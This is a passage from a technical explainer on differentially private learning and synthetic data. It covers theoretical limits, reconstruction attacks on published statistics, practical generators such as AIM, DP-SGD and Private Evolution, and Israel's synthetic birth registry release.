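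Flipping only the labels does not have this effect. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman note in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that with true features and randomly flipped labels, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to identify the parity. The learner tries all 2^d rules and picks the one that fits best. The obstacle is computing time, since even their faster algorithm takes nearly exponential time.

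Noise in the features is more damaging because it accumulates. If the secret set has 20 mutations and the hospital flips each one with probability 10%, the parity of the noisy mutations is correct only 50.6% of the time. Flipping at that rate already uses an ε of 2.2 per mutation, or 44 for the set.

Few real diseases follow a parity rule over many features, so the equivalence matters more for the methods it permits. Kearns's model covers most known methods for learning from noisy data, but many of them choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

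### One release, no follow-up questions

A one-time release does not allow such follow-up questions. The hospital fixes the randomiser, applies it to every row and publishes the file before anyone has trained a model. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call this non-interactive and describe it as "a single publication, without feedback from users". A researcher can train on the file for as many rounds as she likes, but she can't ask for a new noisy measurement of the true records based on her latest model.

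An interactive system can send its current model to a new group of people, who each return a noisy suggestion for improving it, and then repeat the process with the next group. Two-stage training with RRWithPrior is a limited form of interaction, because the noisy labels from the first part of the data affect how the hospital randomises the second.

Daniely and Feldman (2018) show in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* that interaction can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs when whole records are private. Their result depends on a geometric margin, which is a distance, unlike γ, which is a gap between probabilities. Suppose we can place every possible patient at a point inside a ball of radius 1 so that each rule in a class becomes a flat boundary between the patients it labels positive and those it labels negative. The margin is the smallest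 distance between any patient and any of these boundaries. The margin complexity, MC, is 1 divided by the largest margin that any such arrangement achieves, in any number of dimensions.

They prove that a non-interactive learner needs at least about MC^(2/3)/e^ε records to do better than guessing, if it has to work for every distribution of features. For example, a rule might predict diabetes by adding up points for each yes/no feature and checking whether the total passes a threshold, as many clinical risk scores do. If the points can take any values, some patients may be extremely close to the threshold, and MC grows exponentially with the number of features. A non-interactive learner then needs exponentially many records, while an interactive one needs only polynomially many.

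The proof relies on the questions being fixed in advance. If none of them is noticeably correlated with the true rule, the answers are also consistent with the opposite rule, so the learner can't tell which is right. Every rule in the class must therefore be correlated with at least one question. A short list of questions can achieve this only if MC is small.

A large margin is necessary but not always enough. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, prove that for linear rules with margin m, the number of records a non-interactive learner needs can grow exponentially in a power of 1/m. An interactive learner can learn the same rules with about 1/m² rounds and polynomially many records. The power in their bound is below 0.4, so reducing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the exponent by at most 2.5. The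 bound is therefore less alarming for rules with wide margins, although the true requirement could be higher.

There are several ways around the barrier. Daniely and Feldman show that a non-interactive learner can succeed with a number of records polynomial in MC if it already knows how the features are distributed. Public records without labels can substitute for that knowledge. Least-squares regression doesn't need interaction, because its solution depends only on averages of products of two values, and the hospital can plan in advance to measure those averages. This fits the good results Dufraiche and colleagues obtained after correcting noisy census rows. For logistic regression, the number of records needed grows only slightly faster than polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

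When only the labels are private, Chua and colleagues' one-round method achieves the best possible rate for the problems they study, even among fully interactive methods. Interaction doesn't improve the rate for the smooth populations that Berrett and Butucea study either, even though whole records are private there.

*Learning versus Refutation in Noninteractive Local Differential Privacy* (Edmonds, Nikolov and Pitassi, 2022) fully characterises how many records a learner needs, without interaction, to find the best rule in a class even when no rule fits perfectly. The number depends on the approximate γ₂ norm of a matrix built from the class. The paper also shows that learning is about as hard as telling whether the labels follow some rule in the class or are random.

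### Do real images and text meet the assumptions?

Photographs violate the assumption that every region of the feature space contains some data, since random pixels almost never form a picture. They may instead lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the surface's number of dimensions, called the intrinsic dimension, from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, doubling the radius around a point takes in about 2^d times as many neighbours, so d can be estimated from how quickly the distances grow as more neighbours are included.

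| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

The ranges come from using different numbers of neighbours. To check the estimates, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs by varying only ten numbers, and the estimates were close to ten. They then trained networks on generated images and found that a higher intrinsic dimension required more examples, while enlarging the images made almost no difference. Real datasets mostly followed the same pattern, with some exceptions when there were few examples.

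This is encouraging for a data holder who flips only labels. It helps much less if the data holder adds independent noise to every pixel, because the noise spreads the images across all 3,072 dimensions. Pope and colleagues added noise to real images to raise their intrinsic dimension.

The margin is a likely reason that CIFAR-10 is easy, because few photographs are hard to classify as, say, a truck or a frog. Low dimension alone doesn't explain it. With d = 13, β = 1 and γ = 0, halving the excess risk would take about 33,000 times as much data, yet networks do well with 50,000 images in total. With γ = 13, it would take only 2.1 times as much.

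Evidence for β and γ is harder to obtain because both depend on the true label probabilities, and most datasets have only one label per example. The estimators of intrinsic dimension don't use labels, as *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) points out, so a low estimate does not show that similar images have similar label probabilities.

For text, smoothness depends on how one measures distance. "History of diabetes" and "no history of diabetes" differ by one word but need opposite labels. A good embedding might place them far apart, and a hospital could choose such an embedding using public text.

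## Can one sanitised dataset serve every later use?

A trusted hospital can build one synthetic file from all its true records together, instead of randomising each record separately. Because of the post-processing property, researchers can then use the file as often as they like without further privacy loss. However, their results may be wrong, and for some uses they must be, because a file that gave accurate answers to every question about the hospital's patients would let anyone work out who has diabetes.

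### Reconstructing the data from statistics

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003, three years before differential privacy was defined. The following example uses the version of their proof in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose a ward has 20 patients, and an attacker knows everyone's age, sex and postcode but not who has diabetes. The attacker can ask counting questions, such as "How many men over 60 have diabetes?" If no two patients share the same details, the attacker can ask about each of the 2^20 possible groups of patients, or about a million. The hospital answers every question, but changes each answer by up to 1 to protect its patients.

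The attacker then looks for any list of 20 diagnoses that fits every answer to within 1. Suppose a candidate list shows three diabetic patients as healthy. One of the million questions is about exactly those three. The true answer is 3, so the hospital's answer is at least 2, but the list implies 0, so the attacker rejects it. The attacker also rejects any list that shows three healthy patients as diabetic. A list that fits therefore contains at most two errors of each kind, and the attacker gets at least 16 of the 20 diagnoses right. In general, if every answer is off by at most E, the attacker gets at most 4E diagnoses wrong.

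The number of questions doubles with each extra patient, so this attack is impractical for a whole hospital. In Dinur and Nissim's faster attack, the attacker asks a number of random questions proportional to n, uses linear programming to find numbers between 0 and 1, one per patient, that together fit the answers, and then rounds each number to 0 or 1. This attack needs more accurate answers, with errors well below √n, which is 100 for a hospital with 10,000 patients.

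Such attacks also work in practice. Cohen and colleagues describe successful attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer questions about private data safely. The first version of the attack needed a complete list of client ID numbers, but *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) uses linear programming to infer which numbers are in the data. The US Census Bureau carried out a much larger reconstruction in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

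*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that many different datasets may fit the same published statistics. The objection is fair for a short list of tables, but as the hospital accurately answers more varied questions, the datasets that still fit get closer to the true one.

Larger errors do not guarantee privacy either. A hospital could publish the full records of a random half of its patients. Nobody could reconstruct the other half from that file, but it would completely expose the 5,000 patients in it.

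### Fixing the questions in advance

A synthetic file can be used to answer any counting question, but the answer may be inaccurate. *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy* (Blum, Ligett and Roth, 2013) shows how to make the answers accurate for questions chosen in advance. The hospital picks a maximum error α and a class C of questions about what share of patients meets some condition. The method builds a file that gives an answer within α of the true share for every question in C.

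Adding noise to each answer separately would not work for a long list of questions. With k questions about n patients, ε-DP requires Laplace noise of scale up to k/(εn) on each share. For a million questions about 10,000 patients at ε = 1, that scale is 100, while a share lies between 0 and 1.

Blum and colleagues rely on the fact that a small dataset can give accurate answers to a huge number of questions. If the hospital draws m of its records at random, the chance that the sample's answer to a particular question is off by more than α is at most 2e^(−2mα²). With m = ln|C|/α², where |C| is the number of questions, the chance that any answer is off by more than α is at most 2/|C|. So some dataset of m records must answer every question to within α, however many patients the hospital has. For a million questions and an error of 0.05, m is about 5,500.

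The hospital can't publish the sample, because it consists of real records. Instead, it does the following:

1. It lists every possible dataset of m records, including records that no patient has. If there are |X| possible records, this gives |X|^m candidates.
2. It compares each candidate with the true data and notes its largest error on any question in C.
3. It picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(−εn × error/2).

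The last step is called the exponential mechanism. Changing one patient's record changes each candidate's error by at most 1/n, which changes its weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights changes by at most the same factor, so no candidate's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε.

To see how many patients this takes, choose m so that at least one candidate has an error of α/2 or less. Its weight is at least e^(−εnα/4). A candidate with an error above α has a weight below e^(−εnα/2), and there are at most |X|^m of those. Together they are therefore at most |X|^m · e^(−εnα/4) times as likely as the good one. To keep the chance of a bad file below β, it is enough that

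n ≥ (4/(εα)) · (m ln|X| + ln(1/β)), with m = 4 ln|C|/α².

Suppose each record has 40 yes/no features, and C contains a question for every combination in which each feature must be "yes", must be "no" or is ignored. C then has 3^40 questions, or about 12 billion billion. At ε = 1 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 20 million patients for 40 features and about 120 million for 100. The number of patients grows with the square of the number of features, even though the number of questions grows exponentially.

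A hospital with 10,000 patients has too few to meet the formula's requirement, but that requirement is also higher than necessary. For 20 features, the formula requires 5 million patients. Yet 20 features allow only about a million different records, and adding noise to the count of each possible record would give the same accuracy with fewer than 100,000 patients.

Combining the two formulas gives an α³ term, so halving the error takes eight times as many patients. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2016), in *Private Learning and Sanitization*, note that methods with a small δ need only four times as many. Nobody knows whether ε-DP can match this, and *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) still lists the best possible error under ε-DP as an open problem.

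### Measuring the complexity of the questions

Some classes contain infinitely many questions, such as "What share of patients stayed at most t days?" for every possible t. For these, Blum and colleagues replace ln|C| with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of records that the class's conditions can split in every possible way. A threshold on length of stay can include or exclude any one patient, but it can't include the patient with the longer of two stays and exclude the other, so the VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension is d + 1 for conditions that compare a weighted sum of d features with a cut-off.

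The number of patients needed is then of order VC × log|X|/(εα³), up to a logarithmic factor. Without privacy, a random sample of about VC/α² patients is enough to represent a population equally well. Privacy therefore multiplies the sample size by about log|X|/(εα), where log|X| is roughly the length of a record in bits.

The same approach covers training. Beimel and colleagues point out that the share of patients a prediction rule mislabels is the answer to a counting question. If C includes that question for every rule a researcher might choose, the file gives each rule's error rate to within α. The rule that fits the file best then has an error rate on the true records at most 2α higher than that of the best rule available. Including labels in this way at most doubles the VC dimension.

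No ε-DP method can avoid the dependence on VC dimension. Blum and colleagues prove that if the number of records n is at most half the VC dimension, every ε-DP method has an error of at least 1/(2(e^ε + 1)) on some dataset. At ε = 1, this minimum error is about 13 percentage points.

The proof uses a reconstruction attack. Suppose the VC dimension is 20,000, so the questions can split some set of 20,000 possible records in every way, and the hospital's 10,000 patients are half of that set. For every possible half, one of the questions is what share of the patients belong to it. An attacker picks the half with the highest answer on the sanitised dataset, and that half must contain at least a fraction 1 − 2α of the real patients. If α were small, the attacker could tell too reliably whether the hospital had swapped one patient for another, which would violate ε-DP.

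A neural network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension of at least about a million, so no synthetic file based on 10,000 patients can be guaranteed to give the right error rate for every setting of the weights. Ordinary learning theory can't guarantee this for 10,000 real records either, yet large networks often work well. The theorem therefore mainly limits what a hospital can promise about the synthetic file, and a researcher may still get good results from it.

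### Thresholds over an infinite range

The dependence on log|X| is also unavoidable under ε-DP, even for threshold questions. Anyone can use a file that answers these accurately to find an approximate median stay, which lies between the shortest and longest stays. If all n patients stayed exactly x days, x is the only such value, so the procedure must return x with high probability, say 90%.

By group privacy, the procedure must then return x with probability at least 0.9e^(−nε) on every other dataset of n patients. This holds for each possible x, and the probabilities for any one dataset can't add up to more than 1, so n must be at least about ln|X|/ε. If there are infinitely many possible values, no number of patients is enough.

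This argument fails if the guarantee allows a small δ, because δ can absorb such tiny probabilities. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (Bun, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proves that an infinite range is still impossible, and that n must grow at least in proportion to log*|X|. Here log*|X| is the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be applied, starting from |X|, to reach 1 or less. It grows extremely slowly, and is only 5 for the 2^64 values of a 64-bit number.

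A hospital can mostly avoid the problem of an infinite range by rounding. It could record stays in whole hours up to a year, which leaves fewer than 9,000 possible values. Analysts then couldn't use the file to study differences smaller than an hour.

The Littlestone dimension extends this result to other classes. It is defined for a learner who sees one example at a time, predicts its label and is then told the correct one. The dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the examples and their labels can force even the best learner to make. For thresholds over an infinite range, the dimension is infinite because the opponent can keep choosing values between those already labelled and declaring each prediction wrong. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, recount the proof that a class can be learned under (ε,δ)-DP exactly when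 this dimension is finite.

*Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) shows that every class with a finite Littlestone dimension L has an (ε,δ)-DP sanitiser that produces synthetic data and needs about L^6 · √L*/(εα²) records, ignoring logarithmic factors. The L^6 factor alone is a million when L = 10. L* is the same measure as L with the roles of records and rules exchanged.

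Learning a single rule takes far fewer records than producing a sanitised dataset. The best general bound was doubly exponential in L in 2020 and had fallen to about L^5 by early 2026. Moran and Yan reduced it to L log L in October 2026. The sanitiser of Li and colleagues contains a private learner, so a learner that needs fewer records could in principle reduce the number needed for synthetic data too. It is still unknown whether a class with a small VC dimension needs even fewer records.

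### When computing the file takes too long

All these results leave out computing time. In the example with 40 features, the number of candidate datasets has more than 200,000 digits, so no computer could list them. Faster methods exist for some simple classes. For thresholds and intervals on one feature, Blum and colleagues use noisy counts to find cut-off points that divide the patients into groups of nearly equal size, then put the same number of synthetic records in each group.

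Other classes probably have no fast method. In 2009, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed why using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose every real record carries a valid signature, and one question is what share of records do. For the answer to stay accurate, the synthetic file must also contain records with valid signatures. A fast algorithm without the key can't forge new signatures, so it can only copy real records, which violates differential privacy.

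Such questions are artificial, but in 2011 Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan extended the result to two-way marginals, which are questions about pairs of features, such as what share of patients both smoke and have diabetes. If one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a private synthetic file that answers all of these questions accurately for every dataset.

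Publishing the answers is easy. With 40 yes/no features, there are 780 pairs and 3,120 shares. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a hospital with 10,000 patients could publish them all with Gaussian noise of about 1.5 percentage points. Finding a set of records that fits the answers is the difficult part. Blum and colleagues therefore stress that the difficulty depends heavily on the form of the output.

The theorem concerns the worst possible data, and ordinary hospital records do not contain hidden signatures. *DPSyn* (2021), which describes one team's experience in NIST's competitions for private synthetic data, emphasises that fast algorithms may still work on most data in practice. *Private sampling* (2021) cites fast methods that keep the error small for most marginals rather than all, or for typical data rather than the worst case.

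Researchers are still working out when synthetic data is hard to produce. *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026) extends the hardness results from yes/no features to continuous ones. Ponomareva and colleagues note that nobody knows whether synthetic data is easy to produce for questions that correspond to constraint problems a computer can solve quickly.

### Every smooth statistic at once

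A hospital that doesn't know what researchers will ask might want the file to be accurate for every smooth statistic. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1. A smooth statistic is the average over all patients of some function that changes by at most r when no feature changes by more than r. Average age and the average distance from a typical patient are both examples.

ε-DP hides groups of fewer than about 1/ε people, so a file based on n people can show at most about εn separate groups. If the hospital divides the space of d features into εn equal cubes, each has sides of length (εn)^(−1/d). The file can't show where people are within a cube, so a smooth statistic can be wrong by about that length.

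| Features | Error with n = 1,000,000 and ε = 1, up to constants | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 0.25 | about 1,000 times as much |
| 100 | 0.87 | about 10^30 times as much |

A dataset with an error of 0.87 is useless, because a file in which every value is 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5 and would contain no information about anyone.

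Privacy causes only part of this error. Even without privacy protection, a random sample of n people represents the population with an error of about n^(−1/d) for all smooth statistics at once, if d is above 2. At ε = 1, privacy therefore increases the error in estimates about the population by little more than a constant factor. The error is so large because the data must be accurate for every smooth statistic, whereas the average of any one feature would be accurate to about 0.001 or better.

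### When only the labels are private

When only the labels must be private, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of possible records. Beimel and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε and accuracy, a learner with label privacy needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, as it would without privacy.

Suppose the hospital wants to predict diabetes from a blood sugar threshold, and measures blood sugar with unlimited precision. If it has to protect the measurements, it can't privately choose a reliable threshold for every possible dataset. But if the measurements are public, a threshold can split 10,000 patients in at most 10,001 ways. The hospital can use the exponential mechanism to pick a split, favouring those with fewer mistakes. At ε = 1, the chosen threshold has a 95% chance of making at most 25 more mistakes than the best one.

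For larger classes, the number of different ways the rules can label n known patients grows at most as n to the power of the VC dimension. The learner can therefore choose from a limited list of rules, however many the class contains, although compiling that list may take too long.

This learner publishes a single rule. A file with randomly flipped labels is less accurate but can be used for many rules. At ε = 1, an analyst who corrects for the flips could estimate the error rates of all 10,001 thresholds to within about 3 percentage points in 95% of releases. Both approaches leave the blood sugar measurements exposed, and Beimel and colleagues warn that treating features as public is generally unreasonable.

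### Data and questions that avoid the limits

Data with many features can still have a simple structure. If photographs lie near a surface with few dimensions, and the data holder knows that surface from public images, the error for smooth statistics depends on the surface's dimension instead of the number of pixels. But the error is small only if that dimension is very low. CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 13 to 26, which gives an error between 0.43 and 0.66 for 50,000 images at ε = 1, again up to constants.

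Finding the surface from private data is harder, but Moran and Yan show that the difficulty need not depend on the total number of features. In their problem, a record is positive exactly when it lies in some unknown flat subspace of at most d dimensions. Their method considers every subspace of that size that the positive records span, and is more likely to choose one that contains many records and has few dimensions. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, a subspace with one more dimension must contain about 33 more records to be equally likely to be chosen, so one patient's record is very unlikely to add a direction to the result. The number of records needed is proportional to d, but the method requires records to lie exactly in the subspace, which real data rarely do.

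Sparse data, in which many people share the same few records, are also easier to sanitise. Li and colleagues cite an (ε,δ)-DP method that counts how often each record occurs with an error of at most 8 ln(8/δ)/ε, however many different records are possible. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the error is at most about 127 patients. If the hospital's 10,000 patients had only 20 different records, each shared by 500 patients, it could publish all 20 with roughly correct counts. The counts would be useless if every patient's record were unique, because the error could be far larger than the true count of 1.

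Most hospital data have neither property, so the remaining option is to fix a list of questions that the sanitised data should answer. Practical synthetic data generators usually start from such a list. *DPSyn* points out that, for a fixed error, the number of marginal tables a data holder can release grows in proportion to n under ε-DP, and almost as fast as n² if a small δ is allowed.

A researcher can still ask the file about something not on the list, and the answer will look like the others. The hospital should therefore publish the list and the expected error along with the file. It could also keep part of its privacy budget for questions nobody anticipated.

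## Is it better to release synthetic records or to train privately?

If the hospital needs one particular model, it should usually train that model privately. Synthetic records are more useful if it wants many people to work with the data. Both methods require patients to trust the hospital with their true records, but they need far less noise than randomising every record separately.

Ponomareva and colleagues say that a good synthetic dataset is generally harder to produce than a single private model, because it must serve several purposes, including unforeseen ones.

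### Building a table from noisy counts

Most practical generators for tables follow a procedure called select, measure and estimate:

1. Select: the hospital chooses some low-order marginals, which are tables of counts for small groups of columns, such as age band by diabetes.
2. Measure: it counts the patients in each cell and adds Laplace or Gaussian noise.
3. Estimate: it finds a probability distribution over complete records that fits the noisy counts as closely as possible.
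4. Sample: it draws synthetic patients from that distribution.

Fitting the distribution uses only the noisy counts, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and it removes some of the noise. For example, the hospital with 10,000 patients and 40 yes/no features could publish all 780 tables for pairs of features at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of about 150 patients. Diabetes appears in 39 of the tables. Adding the two diabetic cells in one table estimates the number of diabetic patients with a standard error of about 210, but averaging these estimates over all 39 tables reduces the error to about 33.

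Fitting can take too much computing power, since a distribution over 40 yes/no features has about a trillion probabilities. Winning entries in NIST's 2018 and 2020 competitions used Private-PGM, which stores a much smaller model that directly links only the columns the hospital measured together. Private-PGM becomes impractical if too many columns are linked. The 780 tables link every column to every other, so a hospital that used it would have to measure fewer tables.

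A method called AIM (2022) chooses the tables one at a time. In each round it gives every candidate table the score

weight × (total error of the current model's counts − 0.8 × σ × number of cells),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average size of Gaussian noise is 0.8σ, so the second term is the error that measuring the table would itself introduce. If σ is 50, a table with four cells has a penalty of 160 and may be worth measuring, but one with 1,000 cells has a penalty of 40,000. The weight reflects how much the table matters to the questions users want to ask. AIM picks a table with the exponential mechanism, which favours high scores, then measures it and refits the model.

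AIM is still hard to beat. It came out ahead in a 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, cited by Ponomareva and colleagues, although the benchmark left out generators that use large language models. Afonja and colleagues (2025) compared AIM with a language model they had fine-tuned privately and found AIM significantly better.

These methods assume that tables of a few columns capture the important patterns in the data. Suppose three mutations each occur independently with a 50% chance, and a patient has a disease exactly when they carry an odd number of them. Any table of up to three of the four columns shows no pattern, so a generator that measures only such tables would assign the disease at random. A small language model trained on rows of data beat AIM by a wide margin on two datasets that the model's developers had chosen for their complex patterns.

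Rare groups can also disappear in the noise. If 50 patients have the same two uncommon diseases, noise of 150 patients per cell could leave the synthetic file with no such patients or with 200.

Grouping numbers into ranges causes further errors. In a standard census dataset, 91% of people have a capital gain of zero. If a generator divides the range from 0 to 100,000 into 100 equal parts, it puts these people in the same group as those with gains of up to 1,000. When it converts the groups back into numbers, it may give nearly all the people who had no gain a positive one.

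### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Instead of adding noise to the data, DP-SGD adds it to the gradients that adjust the model's weights. In each step of training, the hospital does the following:

1. It draws a random batch, which includes each of its N patients with probability B/N, so the average batch has B patients.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each patient in the batch.
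3. It divides g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), so no patient's gradient is longer than a fixed limit C.
4. It adds up these clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides the result by B.
5. It moves the model's weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.

Adding or removing one patient changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, so each training step is an ordinary use of Gaussian noise. Accounting software then adds up the privacy loss over all training steps. It takes into account that a typical patient is missing from most batches, which greatly reduces the total. The guarantee covers every intermediate version of the model as well as the final one.

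Large models need large batches to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. With a million weights, σ = 1 and B = 100, the noise is typically 10C long, while the average gradient is at most C long. At B = 10,000, the noise falls to 0.1C. But larger batches include each patient more often, so each step uses more of the privacy budget, and they take more computing power. Computing and clipping a gradient for every patient is also slow, because most training software is designed to compute only the average gradient.

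### Training a generator privately

The hospital can also use DP-SGD to train a generator and then publish records that the generator produces. These records have the same privacy guarantee as the generator, no matter how many the hospital draws.

Early work on images used generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce pictures that another cannot distinguish from real ones. Training them is unstable even without privacy, and the noise added for privacy makes it worse. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, have been more successful. Gong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods on nine datasets under the same conditions. Privately trained diffusion models did best overall when they were first trained on easier material, such as public images.

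Public images matter because the model can learn general features such as edges and textures from them without weakening the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues consider it largely impractical to train a high-quality diffusion model on limited private data alone under a strong guarantee. Fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation after training on public images, so one method compresses images and updates only about 10% of the model's weights.

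For text, the hospital can fine-tune a public language model on its letters, with a short prefix such as the diagnosis before each one. Given a prefix, the model then writes a new letter. Tan and colleagues (2025) used this method with a model of 140 million parameters and topics as prefixes. They sorted the private documents by topic, added noise to the count for each topic and generated text in the resulting proportions. The results were as good as, or slightly better than, those from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

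### Writing one letter from a thousand

A hospital that cannot fine-tune a language model can use private inference, which adds randomness only when the model generates text. This loses much less privacy than rewriting each letter separately, because the same noise protects many letters.

Suppose the hospital puts each of 1,000 letters into its own prompt, which asks the model for a similar letter. For every prompt, the model scores each possible next token. The hospital limits the scores to between 0 and 10, averages each token's scores across the prompts and samples one token at a temperature of 1.5. It adds this token to all 1,000 prompts and repeats the process.

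With the same settings, rewriting a single 150-token letter had a total ε of 2,000. Here, replacing one patient's letter can change the average score by only a thousandth as much, so the total ε is 2. If the hospital has 10,000 letters, it can divide them into ten batches and write one synthetic letter from each. The total ε is still 2, because each patient's letter affects only one synthetic letter.

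Generating a second letter from the same batch would use more of the privacy budget, whereas a privately trained generator can write any number without using any more. Some methods save budget by using a public model's prediction whenever it is close enough to the private one, and can produce thousands of examples. InvisibleInk (2025) limits how far the private scores can differ from the public ones, which allows much smaller batches.

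The averaging also tends to lose whatever is unusual. If only one of the 1,000 letters mentions a rare disease, that letter has almost no influence on the next token. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) found that synthetic text from private inference represented the original collection poorly, and that putting similar documents in the same batch helped. A disease with only a few patients would still have too few letters to fill a batch.

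### Voting on a public model's pictures

Private Evolution trains nothing and never shows the private records to the generator. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 photographs of skin conditions:

1. A public image model generates 1,000 candidate pictures.
2. Each real photograph votes for the candidate that it most resembles, according to a public network that turns pictures into lists of numbers.
3. The hospital adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts.
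4. It picks candidates at random in proportion to their noisy counts, and the public model produces variations of them.
5. The variations become the new candidates, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

Only the vote counts depend on private data. Replacing one photograph moves one vote, so at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per round, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5 votes. The average candidate gets 10 votes. If five photographs show a rare rash, their votes are no larger than the noise, and the rash may disappear from the candidates after a round or two. If the public model never generated anything like the rash, those five votes go to pictures of something else.

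The method therefore assumes that the public model already covers the subject, and it works very well when this is true. On CIFAR-10, with a model trained on similar public photographs, Private Evolution reached an FID below 7.9 at ε = 0.67 in 2023, while earlier methods needed an ε of about 32 for similar quality. It did worse on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue that look little like ordinary photographs. A classifier trained on Private Evolution's synthetic images was 79.6% accurate at ε = 7.6, compared with 91.1% at ε = 10 for private fine-tuning.

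Using simulators, such as computer graphics software, to produce candidates can help with subjects that public models generate badly. Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues (2025) found that this tripled accuracy and reduced FID by 80% at ε = 10. When Swanberg and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Private Evolution with a language model to tables, the synthetic data were poor, probably because tables differ too much from the text that such models are trained on.

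Ponomareva and colleagues prefer Private Evolution when there are fewer than 5,000 images or ε is below 1, and private fine-tuning when there are more than 10,000 images and ε is around 10.

### Comparing the routes

| | Noise in each record | Synthetic records | Final model trained with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom patients must trust | Nobody, if they add the noise themselves | The hospital | The hospital |
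| Further uses | Any, at no privacy cost | Any, at no privacy cost | Only what the model can do; each new model costs more privacy |
| Accuracy at the same ε | Lowest, unless only labels need protection | Good for whatever the generator preserves | Usually highest for the chosen task |
| Computing | Very little | From modest for small tables to very heavy for images and text | Heavy, and again for each new model |

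The methods differ in accuracy when the hospital counts diabetic patients at ε = 1. If the hospital publishes only this count, Laplace noise gives it a standard deviation of 1.4 patients. If it estimates the count from the 780 noisy tables, the error is about 33 patients. If it randomly flips labels, the error is about 96 patients, and the other 39 features have no protection.

The direct count is the most accurate because it uses the whole privacy budget for one purpose, as DP-SGD does for one model. This advantage shrinks as the hospital adds purposes, because each new model, and each trial run to tune it, uses more of the budget.

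Researchers can reuse a synthetic file freely, but they have to check that it suits their purpose. Ponomareva and colleagues note that synthetic pictures can look good and still be poor training data, and that noise can cause false positives in statistical tests. For labelled data, they mention comparing a model's error rates between groups, such as men and women, as one way to find groups for which the generator works poorly.

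### Israel's registry of live births

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of the country's 2014 births, with ε = 9.98 and δ = 0. Hod and Canetti (2024) designed the release with the ministry and describe the process in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*. The file has 165,915 rows, one for each single-baby birth left after data cleaning. Its six columns are the month, the mother's age, how many live births she has had, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. Every column except month and sex gives values as ranges.

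Hod and Canetti first suggested publishing noisy statistics, but the ministry insisted on individual records. Officials then objected to synthetic data, which had a bad reputation among medical researchers and might look like an attempt to hide something. They accepted it after the team added a "faithfulness" test, which pairs each synthetic row with a different real one and checks that nearly all pairs are similar.

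The team tried several generators on public records of US births and kept only the settings that passed all its tests at least 10% of the time. All of these settings used PrivBayes, which learns from noisy counts how each column depends on a few others. The program in the ministry's secure system then picked one of these settings at random, trained a generator and tested the file it produced, and repeated this until a file passed.

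Each round used ε = 4 for the generator and ε = 0.99 for the tests. Normally, every failed round would add to the total, but here the whole search costs only twice as much as a single round. If a round passes with probability p, the search releases a given file with probability

(chance that one round produces this file and it passes)/p.

Replacing one birth changes the numerator and p by a factor of at most e^4.99 each, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most e^9.98. This bound holds only if the failed files and the number of attempts stay secret.

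The released file passed all eight tests. The test results also depend on private data, so they include a little noise, which is why one of the errors is negative.

| Test | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any table of counts, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% |
| Largest ratio between real and synthetic counts within one column | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Largest error in the average number of births per mother | 0.3 | −0.01 |
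| Largest error in average birth weight | 100 g | 29 g |
| Largest error in the average length of pregnancy | 1 week | 0.06 weeks |
| Total error in the coefficients of a regression that predicts birth weight | 30 | 27.2 |
| Difference in the average prediction error of that regression | 5 g | 0.35 g |
| Synthetic rows with no similar real row to pair with | 5% | 3.9% |

The three tests of averages cover all births and broad groups, such as mothers aged 35 and over, so the file is quite accurate for common groups. But the reported error of 0.44% is about 730 births, so a group of 500 could be missing from the file without exceeding it. The ratio test protects small groups only if a single column defines them. It covers mothers under 18, for example, but not mothers under 18 who gave birth before week 29.

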